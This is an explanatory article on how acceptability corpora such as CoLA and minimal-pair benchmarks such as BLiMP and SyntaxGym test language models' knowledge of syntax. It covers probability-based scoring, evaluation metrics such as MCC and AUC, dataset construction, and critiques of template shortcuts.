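# Acceptability corpora and minimal-pair benchmarks for testing what language models know about syntax

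## What acceptability judgments measure and how the two kinds of test use them

Acceptability corpora and minimal-pair benchmarks are datasets for testing how much of a language's grammar a language model has learned. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to assign probabilities to words and sentences. Both kinds of dataset are based on a method linguists have used since the 1950s, in which they ask native speakers, often just themselves, whether a sentence sounds right.

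English speakers accept "The cats annoy Tim" and reject "The cats annoys Tim" because a plural subject needs a plural verb. In an acceptability corpus, the two sentences would be separate items, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and a model under test must classify them one at a time. In a minimal-pair benchmark, they form a single item called a minimal pair, whose members differ in one grammatical respect. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence and scores the item as correct if the acceptable one has the higher probability. People can do the same task by picking the better sentence, which linguists call a forced choice.

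The best-known acceptability corpus is CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of examples from linguistics publications that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). The pair about the cats comes from the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). They used a program to generate its sentences from templates. For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues chose yes-or-no judgments of single sentences because linguists mostly publish judgments in that form and the leading theories of syntax make yes-or-no predictions. A test built only from pairs could not show whether a model's judgments match those predictions.

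A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, but researchers have no agreed way to turn the probability of a single sentence into a judgment of acceptable or unacceptable. So to test a model on CoLA, they usually first train a classifier on its labelled sentences. Warstadt and colleagues point out in the BLiMP paper that this makes it impossible to separate what the model already knew from what the training added. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because researchers can compare the probabilities of the two sentences without training a classifier.

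### Acceptability and grammaticality

Acceptability is how natural a sentence sounds to native speakers, and researchers observe it through speakers' judgments. Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of the language, which linguists infer rather than observe directly.

Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) warned against confusing grammaticality with acceptability and gave examples of grammatical sentences that people find awkward or hard to understand. "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" breaks no rule of English, but it is clumsy, and most people would move "up" next to "called". A sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is worse. The rules that allow one relative clause inside a noun phrase also allow a second inside the first, but readers struggle to follow the result. Chomsky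 attributed this difficulty to memory.

People also accept some ungrammatical sentences. Many accept "The key to the cabinets are on the table", although the subject is "key" and the verb should be "is". Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction, because the nearby plural "cabinets" attracts the verb. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, list it among several well-known mismatches between acceptability and grammaticality. They say most syntacticians assume such cases are fairly rare, and so treat acceptability as a working guide to grammaticality. Anyone who treats scores on either kind of dataset as measures of grammatical knowledge relies on that assumption.

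The terms grammaticality and acceptability follow Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of the language in actual situations. When people use language, they run out of memory, get distracted, and abandon sentences halfway. An acceptability judgment is part of performance, so knowledge of grammar is one of several causes that affect it. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) make the same distinction in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* and list the plausibility of the meaning and processing difficulty as other causes.

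Linguists rely on judgments because recordings and written text, though plentiful, are limited as evidence about syntax. Recorded speech is full of false starts and slips, so it does not display the rules cleanly. The sentences that would decide between two theories often combine several unusual constructions, and Lau and colleagues note that such sentences may be so rare that they never turn up in observed speech. A sentence's absence from a corpus also doesn't show that it violates a rule, since people may have had no occasion to say it. With judgments, a linguist can build the exact sentence in question and ask speakers whether it is acceptable.

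According to Schütze's *The empirical base of linguistics*, linguists have no systematic procedure for eliciting acceptability judgments, and the judgments look so unstable that many people have wanted to drop them as data. Chomsky had conceded in 1965 that reliable procedures were scarce, but he argued that any replacement test would have to agree with speakers' intuitions in the clear cases before anyone could trust it in the unclear ones. This is a good defence of judgments on sentences like the ones about the cats, but a weaker defence of judgments on subtle examples that linguists themselves disagree about.

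Another dispute is whether acceptability and grammaticality come in degrees. Chomsky thought that acceptability does and that grammaticality probably does too. Lau and colleagues collected ratings from many speakers and found gradation in individual judgments as well as in averages. The CoLA paper does not deny this, but defends yes-or-no labels on the grounds that linguists generally design their published examples to be clearly good or clearly bad.

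### How a model assigns a probability to a sentence

A causal language model, also called autoregressive, predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is of this kind. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole sentence, its string probability. The product is tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add:

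log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a sentence, "cats" 0.001 after "The", "annoy" 0.002 after "The cats", and "Tim" 0.001 after "The cats annoy". The whole sentence then has a probability of one in ten billion, or a natural logarithm of about −23.0. If "annoys" gets only 0.0002 after "The cats" and "Tim" keeps its probability of 0.001, the log probability of "The cats annoys Tim" is about −25.3. Neither figure means much alone, but the difference between them comes only from the verb and whatever follows it, because "The" and "cats" contribute the same amount to both.

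Masked language models, such as Google's BERT, learn by filling in blanks. During training the program hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. This leaves no left-to-right sequence of predictions to multiply, and, as *Transparency at the Source* (2023) states, a sentence's probability does not decompose into the probabilities of masked tokens. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore evaluated a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. They hide each token in turn, take the log-probability of the true token given all the others, and add up the results:

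PLL(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(wₙ | all other tokens)

In "The cats annoy Tim", the agreement between noun and verb affects the sum twice, once when the model predicts "annoy" given "cats" and once when it predicts "cats" given "annoy". The sum can be used to rank sentences, but it is not the probability of the sentence and is not directly comparable to a causal model's log-probability.

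The substitute also has a flaw, which Kauf and Ivanova (2023) found and fixed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. BERT splits a rare word such as "souvenir" into three pieces. When the program hides only the first piece, the other two make it easy to predict, which inflates the word's score. The fix is to hide all later pieces of the word along with the target piece. On BLiMP, this slightly raised the scores of all four masked models they tried. The largest gain was 1.3 points, from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

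A string's probability is still different from its grammaticality. Konvička's *Colorless green ideas and the others* traces the famous illustration to the opening pages of Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsense, and nobody had any reason to say either. As Sprouse and colleagues reconstruct the argument, every run of two or more words in either string is also odd in meaning, so a theory based on how often word strings occur should treat the two as about equally improbable. Yet speakers find the first well formed though meaningless, pronounce it with normal intonation and remember it easily, while they read the second out like a list.

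The argument failed as a claim about numbers. Niu and Penn (2020) report in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling* that Fernando Pereira built a statistical model in 2000 that rated the original sentence roughly 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Sprouse and colleagues got a ratio of about 38 with a much cruder model that looks only at runs of three words. Even a simple model can therefore generalize enough to rank this pair correctly.

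Acceptability is still distinct from probability, and ordinary sentences show the difference better than nonsense does. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, as Lau and colleagues observe, but people write about cats far more often. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable, because each added word multiplies the probability by another number below one. An ungrammatical sentence can even be more probable than a grammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

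Lau and colleagues prove that no threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Lowering the threshold raises that limit but keeps it finite, while a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. Lau and colleagues do grant that acceptable sentences are more probable than unacceptable ones when other things are equal, and the designers of both kinds of test have had to control for those other things. In a minimal pair, the two sentences share nearly all their words. With single sentences, researchers either correct the probability for length and word frequency or train a classifier instead of using raw probability.

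### From graded ratings to CoLA and BLiMP

Researchers were training neural networks on linguists' example sentences by 2000, and others soon generated unacceptable sentences by machine, for instance by deleting words from real ones. Lau and colleagues did the most to connect language models with human judgments. They took 500 sentences from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English, and used Google Translate to translate them into four languages and back, which produced 2,000 more sentences with varying amounts of damage. Crowd workers rated all 2,500 sentences. Models trained only on raw text then predicted the average ratings, after a correction for sentence length and word frequency. Sprouse and colleagues report correlations of 0.41 for a model of three-word sequences and 0.53 for a recurrent neural network. They were not persuaded by these results,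 objecting that translation errors do not come in controlled sets and may miss the constructions that syntacticians argue about. CoLA (2018) again used linguists' own examples with yes-or-no labels, but on a far larger scale, with 10,657 sentences, of which 70.5% are acceptable.

Minimal pairs were first used with language models to test one rule, subject-verb agreement. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took sentences from Wikipedia and tested whether an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads word by word, could tell if the next verb should be singular or plural. An LSTM trained directly on this task made errors in under 1% of cases overall, but in 17.6% when four nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases, and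 the team concluded that ordinary language modelling was not enough to learn the rule. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, largely overturned that result with better-tuned networks. Following Chomsky, they also replaced the content words with random ones so that meaning could not help; in Italian, accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 85.5%. Both teams compared the singular and plural forms of a single word in each sentence, usually but not always a verb. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, compared whole sentences. This let them include contrasts such as "No students have ever lived here" against "Most students have ever lived here", where the error comes from combining two separated words, "most" and "ever". They used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs covering three phenomena,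 or broad areas of grammar. BLiMP extended the method to twelve phenomena, divided into 67 paradigms (specific contrasts) of 1,000 pairs each.

### Pair accuracy, MCC and AUC

For minimal pairs the usual score is pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = (pairs in which the acceptable sentence scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

Guessing yields 50%, since exactly one of the two sentences in each pair is acceptable. A pair counts the same whether the acceptable sentence is a million times more probable or only slightly more probable.

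Plain accuracy is a poor score for CoLA, because about seven sentences in ten are acceptable and a classifier that never rejects anything would look respectable. CoLA's designers therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of yes-or-no values, here the true labels and the predicted ones. Write TP for acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts, TN for unacceptable sentences that it rejects, FP for unacceptable sentences that it accepts, and FN for acceptable sentences that it rejects. Then

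MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect classifier scores 1, predictions unrelated to the labels score 0 on average, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, and a classifier gets 60 of those 70 right and 15 of the other 30. Its accuracy is 75%. It has 60 true positives, 10 false negatives, 15 true negatives and 15 false positives, so the numerator of the MCC is 900 − 150 = 750 and the denominator is √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or about 1,984. The MCC is about 0.38. A classifier that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 70%, only five points lower, but its MCC is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also have different MCCs. One that gets 50 of the 70 and 25 of the 30 right also has an accuracy of 75%, but its MCC is about 0.50 because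 it identifies most of the unacceptable sentences.

To compute an MCC from a language model's probabilities, someone has to choose a cutoff between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Niu and Penn object that the choice is often hard to defend, and that the MCC then ignores how far above or below the cutoff each sentence falls. One way around the cutoff is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one:

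AUC = (comparisons that the acceptable sentence wins + half of the ties) ÷ (acceptable sentences × unacceptable sentences)

The AUC is based on comparing every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one, as in the Mann–Whitney test. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Pair accuracy can be perfect while AUC is near chance, even though both measure how often acceptable sentences are more probable than unacceptable ones. For example, 100 minimal pairs might vary so much in topic and length that probabilities differ much more between pairs than within them. If the acceptable sentence is slightly more probable in every pair, pair accuracy is 100%. AUC, however, compares every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one. Each acceptable sentence is more probable only than its own partner and the unacceptable sentences in less probable pairs. The acceptable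 sentence is therefore more probable in 5,050 of the 10,000 comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.505.

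## Collecting published examples or generating pairs from templates

Both kinds of test need unacceptable sentences, and ordinary text contains very few. Native speakers make some mistakes, but these are unlabeled, and people hardly ever break most rules by accident. An English speaker might say "The key to the cabinets are on the table" but would not say "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" Dataset builders therefore collect sentences that linguists invented for their publications, use programs to make real sentences unacceptable, or generate new sentences from templates.

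Damaging real sentences is the easiest way to make unacceptable ones. Wagner and colleagues did this in 2009 by deleting words, inserting words or changing verb forms, according to Warstadt and colleagues' CoLA paper. Lau and colleagues translated sentences into other languages and back, with a similar effect. A 2026 study still used the method, inserting, deleting or shuffling words to make its ungrammatical sentences, according to Li and Kim's *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (2026).

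But such a program doesn't record which rule it has broken, if any. If it deletes "old" from "The old man slept", the sentence is still fine. If it deletes "the", the sentence violates one rule, and if it shuffles the words, the sentence may violate several. Sprouse and colleagues objected to round-trip translation for this reason, as did Warstadt and colleagues in the BLiMP paper. Linzen and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the number of a verb in sentences from Wikipedia, but that method works only for agreement. CoLA's designers generated fake sentences to give their classifiers extra training, but didn't include them in the corpus.

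### Turning published examples into CoLA

Warstadt and colleagues took CoLA's sentences from 23 publications dated between 1967 and 2013. The largest source, with 1,965 sentences, is an undergraduate syntax textbook by Kim and Sells. Levin's reference work on English verbs supplied 1,459, and another 1,029 came from Ross's 1967 dissertation on islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. Six textbooks account for about half the corpus, and most of the other sources are papers on a single topic, such as comparatives or coordination. The designers used every suitable example from each source, so the corpus contains both "They can sing" and the unacceptable "The more books I ask to whom he will give, the more he reads".

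Published examples have two advantages over damaged text. They are already labeled, since linguists put an asterisk in front of sentences they consider unacceptable, and CoLA keeps the original author's judgment wherever possible. They are also short, because a linguist making a point about one construction leaves out everything else. An unacceptable example therefore tends to look very much like an acceptable one and to have a single identifiable fault.

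Some starred examples are still unsuitable for a test that shows a classifier nothing but a string of words. The designers removed four kinds by hand:

- Pragmatic anomalies, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". The sentence is interpretable, but only in an odd scenario, and a classifier would need to know how long falls take in order to reject it.
- Unavailable meanings, such as "He loves John" with the intended meaning that John loves himself. The sentence is perfectly good if "he" is someone else, and there is no simple way to tell a classifier which reading to judge.
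- Violations of prescriptive rules, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with". People learn these rules from explicit teaching, so linguists do not count them as part of a native speaker's grammar.
- Nonce words, such as "arrivable" in "This train is arrivable". Many models of the time had a fixed list of words and could not have represented this one.

The unacceptable sentences that remain contain errors of form ("Maryann should leaving"), of structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or of meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). These are not always easy to distinguish from the excluded kinds. "Kim persuaded it to rain" is bad because rain can't be persuaded, which one could also call knowledge of the world. The designers treat it as a fact about the verb "persuade", which needs an animate object, and they describe their classification as informal. The exclusions apply only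 to unacceptable sentences, so any acceptable example could be included.

Besides yes-or-no judgments, linguists commonly use "?" for a slightly odd sentence, "??" for a worse one, and "#" for one whose problem lies in its meaning or use. CoLA excludes the examples marked "?" or "#" and labels those marked "??" or "*?" unacceptable. Fewer than 3% of the examples had marks of this kind, so the exclusions barely affected the size of the corpus, but they removed some of the borderline sentences that would have been hardest to fit into two categories.

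The designers had to rewrite other examples. Linguists save space by putting optional words in brackets, as in "Betsy buttered (*at) the toast", which is acceptable only without "at". The designers split such examples into separate entries, in this case "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast". These would make a good minimal pair, but a test on CoLA scores them one at a time. The designers also expanded fragments into full sentences. They turned the starred phrase "the Bill's book" into "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is still unacceptable.

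The designers also replaced every word outside the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, so that a model wouldn't fail merely because it didn't know a word. They chose the replacements by hand to preserve the author's point. For example, they changed "That new handle unscrews easily" to "That new handle detaches easily", because "detach", like "unscrew", can take the thing being detached as its subject. A program that picked any common verb might have produced "That new handle buys easily", which is unacceptable, without anyone noticing that the original label no longer applied.

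Finally, the designers divided the corpus by source. Seventeen of the publications form the in-domain part, with 8,551 sentences for training, 527 for development (checking progress and adjusting settings) and 530 for the final test. The other six form the out-of-domain part, with 516 sentences for development, 533 for testing and none for training. These six include a textbook and papers on passives, relative clauses and sluicing, the construction in "Someone called, but I don't know who". The division helps to detect two kinds of overfitting. A classifier that has memorized particular training sentences will do badly on both test sets. If it has instead learned patterns specific to the training publications, such as the verbs and constructions they use most, it may do well on new sentences from those publications and badly on sentences from the other six. The designers keep the test labels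 private, and researchers submit their predictions to a website for scoring.

### Generating BLiMP's pairs from templates

Warstadt and colleagues had to generate all of BLiMP artificially because they wanted a large supply of unacceptable sentences and many examples of each contrast, without anything else interfering. They used a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, whereas earlier generated datasets, including Marvin and Linzen's, used fewer than 200. Each entry has features for its form (such as singular or plural), its syntax (such as whether a verb takes an object) and its meaning (such as whether a noun is animate). These features allow a program to respect selectional restrictions, the limits on the kinds of subject and object a verb allows. For instance, it can avoid "The chair explored Tuesday" because "explore" needs an animate subject.

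For each paradigm, linguists wrote a template that gives the order of the phrases in the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence. A script then fills the positions with words from the vocabulary. One paradigm tests whether "this", "that", "these" and "those" agree with the following noun. Its template, slightly simplified, is

subject + verb + demonstrative + noun

The table shows how a script could build two of the pairs that appear in the BLiMP paper.

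| Step | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a verb that takes an object | explored | had bought |
| Choose a subject that the verb allows | Craig | Rachelle |
| Choose an object noun that the verb allows | grocery store | chair |
| Choose a demonstrative that agrees with the noun | that | that |
| Acceptable sentence | Craig explored that grocery store. | Rachelle had bought that chair. |
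| Change the number of the noun | grocery stores | chairs |
| Unacceptable sentence | Craig explored that grocery stores. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |

The script repeats these steps until it has 1,000 pairs, which the designers assumed would be enough to limit random noise. A companion paradigm keeps the noun and changes the demonstrative, so the unacceptable sentence is "Rachelle had bought those chair". The designers included such companions wherever they could. A model that assigns a higher probability to "chair" than to "chairs" would get the second pair in the table right without any knowledge of agreement, but this preference doesn't help when both sentences end in "chair".

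Other templates are less specific. One paradigm contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that normally needs a negation, a question or something similar around it. The template specifies only that a verb phrase follows "clearly" or "ever". The script draws from all the verbs in the vocabulary and adds whatever the chosen verb requires, such as an object, a prepositional phrase or a clause. Sentences in the same paradigm can therefore differ considerably in structure, but the two sentences in a pair always contain the same verb phrase.

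The designers included only contrasts they could show with two sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item. In some paradigms, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, as in "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The designers measured length in vocabulary entries, so a few pairs differ by a word because "drop by" counts as one entry, just as "visit" does. They report that it is generally random whether the longer sentence is the acceptable one.

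These limits exclude some tests that a syntactician would want. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can work out, usually makes a sentence shorter, so BLiMP includes only a special case in which the length stays the same, such as "Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several" against "Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big". The paradigms on irregular verbs use only real words, so they include "The forgot newspaper article was bad" but nothing with "breaked". BLiMP leaves out such forms for the same reason that CoLA leaves out "arrivable", which is that some models would not have the word in their vocabulary.

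### Variety against control

CoLA's sentences vary in length, vocabulary, topic and construction all at once, in a mixture that nobody chose. The proportion of acceptable sentences also depends on the source, from 57.1% in a paper on relative clauses to 84.5% in one of the textbooks, whereas in BLiMP it is exactly half by design. When a classifier gets a CoLA sentence wrong, we can't tell from the error alone which property of the sentence was responsible. The labels don't help, because they mark sentences as unacceptable without giving the reason.

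To find out how classifiers handled particular constructions, Warstadt and colleagues had to label every sentence in the development set by hand, marking which of 15 broad classes of construction it contained. The average sentence received 3.22 labels, so it is still hard to attribute an error to one construction. In the BLiMP files that Warstadt and colleagues released, every pair is labeled with its paradigm and phenomenon, so anyone can compute a separate score for each without further annotation.

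The number of published examples is also limited. CoLA's designers thought its roughly 10,000 sentences were probably too few to train a recurrent network from scratch, so they first trained one to distinguish real sentences from fake ones. A template can generate as many sentences as needed, but they are all very similar.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argue that this sameness lets models succeed without much grammar. In four of BLiMP's six paradigms on subject-verb agreement, the subject stands right next to the verb, so a model that has learned which pairs of neighbouring words are common can get the answer. The other two put a second noun in between, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake" against "The sisters of Cheryl bakes", but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so the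 rule "agree with the first noun" works every time. That rule fails for sentences like "For the sisters, Cheryl bakes", where the first noun is plural and the verb is singular, but the templates never produce them. The paradigms on reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" are simpler still, because only one noun comes before the pronoun.

To measure the problem, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it and have no representation of sentence structure. They trained one on the words in transcripts of speech to children and another on the parts of speech in the same transcripts. At least one of the two did better than BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on similar material, on roughly a third of BLiMP's 67 paradigms. A neural network with far more training data would be harder to beat, so this comparison is less informative about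 current models than about small ones. But the flaw in the templates is the same for every model, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues consider about half of the paradigms uninformative because of it.

BLiMP's designers, Warstadt and colleagues, had also tested a 5-gram model, trained on 3.1 billion words of news text, and had come to a more favourable conclusion. The model got only 61.2% of all pairs right, so they inferred that local word patterns alone would probably not solve the benchmark. This is true of BLiMP as a whole, but the model's accuracy varied enormously between paradigms. It got 100% on one with pairs like "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" and "Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne", and 1% on the one that contrasts "Should Monica ever grin?" with "Monica should ever grin". A high score on the first of these paradigms is no evidence that a model has learned anything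 about structure. Having 1,000 pairs doesn't change that, because any shortcut in the template is present in all of them.

Templates also produce some strange sentences. The vocabulary's features rule out the worst combinations but still allow "Sam ran around some glaciers", an example given in BLiMP. BLiMP argues that this does no harm because both sentences in the pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammatical contrast. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that the implausibility might interact with the contrast. For example, people may find an error harder to notice in a sentence that is already odd. They cite work by Sprouse and colleagues suggesting that implausible meanings can affect human judgments even in forced-choice tasks.

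The designers' argument is strongest when the two sentences mean the same thing. In their paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues reason that a sentence's probability depends on both whether it is grammatical and how likely people are to express its message. If both sentences in a pair convey the same message, the message's probability cancels out in the comparison, however bizarre the message is. The sentences in the BLiMP pair "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores" have nearly the same message. In another BLiMP pair, "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", the verb that makes the second sentence unacceptable also changes the message.

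The SCaMP benchmark can measure the effect of implausibility because it has 67,000 plausible pairs and 67,000 implausible ones built on the same structures. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used it to test small LSTMs that they had trained on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children. Excluding the pairs on recursion, which they analysed separately, an ordinary LSTM got 73.2% of the plausible pairs right and 71.2% of the implausible ones. A second LSTM, which they had first trained on artificial languages, got 73.3% and 72.1%. Implausibility therefore lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The critics are right that it has an effect, but the effect is small compared with the differences between paradigms, at least for models of this kind.

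Templates are better than collections of published examples for lengthening a dependency while keeping the rest of the sentence the same. In SCaMP's recursion pairs, for example, "The book on the chair is blue" is acceptable and "The book was on the chair is blue" is not, and the test compares the probability of "is blue" after each beginning. A template can lengthen the dependency by adding "in the room" and "by the kitchen" to both sentences. If accuracy falls as phrases are added, the researcher can attribute the fall to the longer dependency. CoLA could show this only if a linguist had published the whole series.

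Templates also build assumptions into every pair, so one questionable assumption can affect hundreds of sentences, while a questionable judgment in CoLA affects only one. BLiMP's vocabulary assigns a gender to each first name, so the benchmark counts "Mary hugged himself" as unacceptable. It does the same with "Mary hugged themselves" and never includes "Mary hugged themself". Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs at least a weak association between names and genders to do well on some paradigms. A model without that association could have learned the rule for reflexive pronouns perfectly and still fail.

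### SyntaxGym and the Linguistic Inquiry pairs

Other test builders have tried to keep the control of minimal pairs without mass production. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 test suites, 33 of them adapted from earlier studies, in a collection that researchers know as SyntaxGym. A suite typically has only 20 to 30 items, and its authors wrote them to avoid implausible sentences. Most suites present each item in four versions, which combine two choices for one part of the sentence with two choices for another. One item, slightly shortened, looks like this:

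| | ... was eat a hot meal | ... was a hot meal |
|---|---|---|
| What he did ... | acceptable | unacceptable |
| What he devoured ... | unacceptable | acceptable |

The score depends only on the surprisal of the final phrase. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so less expected words have higher surprisal. A model that has learned the construction should assign lower surprisal to "eat a hot meal" after "did" than after "devoured", and lower surprisal to "a hot meal" after "devoured" than after "did". Each comparison uses the same final words, so their frequency doesn't affect the result. An item counts as correct only if the model gets both comparisons right. A model that assigns lower surprisal to almost anything after "did" than after "devoured" will pass the first comparison and fail the second. Because items combine conditions in this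 way, guessing yields about 25% across the suites, compared with 50% on BLiMP.

The format can also test expectations about sentences that are all grammatical. "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" is a garden-path sentence. Readers first take "kicked" to be what the child did, then stumble at "found" because the child was actually the one kicked. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", or beginning the sentence with "The child who was kicked", prevents the misreading. Hu and colleagues test whether either change makes "found" less surprising, and whether the choice of verb matters less when "who was" is present. All four versions are grammatical, so this test could not be written using CoLA's labels or BLiMP's pairs.

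The drawback is that these suites are small. In a suite of 20 to 30 items, a single item changes the score by three to five percentage points. Hu and colleagues later extracted the SyntaxGym material that suits whole-sentence scoring and got 1,018 pairs, compared with about 67,000 from BLiMP.

Another compromise is to keep linguists' own examples but collect them in pairs. Sprouse and colleagues in 2013 and Mahowald and colleagues in 2016 randomly sampled contrasts from papers in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and asked native speakers to rate each sentence. A random sample reflects what the journal published, while CoLA's contents depend on which 23 works its designers chose. The pairs are as varied as CoLA's sentences, and researchers can still use them to test a language model without training a classifier. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a larger set of this kind, LI-Adger,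 because its examples are structurally diverse and linguists had already tried to keep vocabulary and meaning from interfering. LI-Adger adds examples from Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, which is also one of CoLA's sources, and has 4,066 sentences by Li and Kim's count.

Many of these pairs are not minimal. Hu and colleagues found an acceptable sentence beginning "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck" paired with the unacceptable "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". A linguist can see that the pair is meant to show that "fall" allows an object made from the same root and "emerge" does not. But a language model's preference could also come from the different nouns or the large difference in length. Hu and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs below the 75th percentile of edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other.

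## Which parts of grammar each kind of test covers

Linguists have no agreed list of the core phenomena of English, so nobody can say whether CoLA or BLiMP covers them all. In the CoLA paper, Warstadt and colleagues add that even with such a list, designers of a balanced test would have to decide whether to weight phenomena equally, by how often they occur in ordinary text, or by how many separate contrasts linguists have found in them. They assume CoLA leans toward the last option, because linguistics articles mostly record new facts and avoid repetition. BLiMP's designers used several textbooks as an informal guide and included most of the recurring topics that minimal pairs could illustrate.

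### The constructions in CoLA

CoLA came with no list of phenomena, since its designers took whatever the 23 publications contained. The best guide to its coverage is their hand annotation of the 1,043 development sentences, which has 63 finer features as well as the 15 broad classes. Their paper describes eight of the classes:

| Class | Sentences it includes |
|---|---|
| Simple | those with no special syntactic structure |
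| Adjunct | those with optional modifiers of nouns or verb phrases |
| Complement clause | those with one clause embedded in another |
| Infinitive | those with an embedded verb phrase such as "to win" |
| Argument alternation | those with a less basic arrangement of subject and objects, such as passives |
| Binding | those with pronouns whose reference depends on structure |
| Question | those with questions or relative clauses |
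| Violation | those with an error of word form or meaning, or an extra or missing word |

Argument alternations are the most common of these, appearing in more than 40% of the sentences. They are frequent in English, and several of CoLA's sources are about them, including Levin's reference work on verbs. Most of the other classes appear in 10–20% of the sentences, which the designers consider fairly balanced. These percentages may not hold for the whole corpus, because the six out-of-domain publications supply about half of the development set but only a tenth of CoLA.

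An error is hard to trace to one rule because each sentence belongs to 3.22 classes on average, and most of the classes record what a sentence contains. Only the violation class concerns what is wrong with it. For example, CoLA labels "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" unacceptable. The sentence would be fine without "that", because a question word in English cannot come from the subject position right after "that". By the definitions in the table, the sentence contains a question, a complement clause and an adjunct. If a classifier wrongly accepts it, the classifier's score drops on all three classes, although the adjunct "first" has nothing to do with the problem.

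Warstadt and colleagues therefore wrote five extra test sets, each covering a single contrast in very simple sentences. These gave much more specific results than the classes could. One of their classifiers had an MCC of 0.988 on basic word order ("Bo read the book" against "Bo the book read"), 0.277 on subject-verb agreement, and only 0.059 on questions such as "What did John fry?" against "What did John fry the potato?"

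CoLA's coverage also affects what classifiers learn, because researchers train them on it. The designers suspected that their classifiers did badly on agreement because CoLA has few relevant examples; they estimated that errors of word form make up about 6% of the corpus. By contrast, Warstadt and Bowman reported in 2019 that argument structure, which concerns the subjects and objects a verb allows, was one of the strongest areas for classifiers trained on CoLA. When Warstadt and colleagues tested language models on BLiMP without such training, all the models did relatively poorly on argument structure. The researchers point out that a large proportion of CoLA concerns this topic, so the classifiers were trained on many examples of it.

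### BLiMP's twelve phenomena

BLiMP's designers fixed the phenomena in advance. In the table, a slash separates the acceptable wording from the unacceptable one.

| Phenomenon | Paradigms | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | whether a reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers to | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. |
| Argument structure | 9 | which subjects and objects a verb allows | Aaron breaks / appeared the glass. |
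| Binding | 7 | where the noun that a reflexive refers to can be | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. |
| Control and raising | 5 | which predicates can come before an infinitive | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | whether "this" or "these" matches its noun | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice. |
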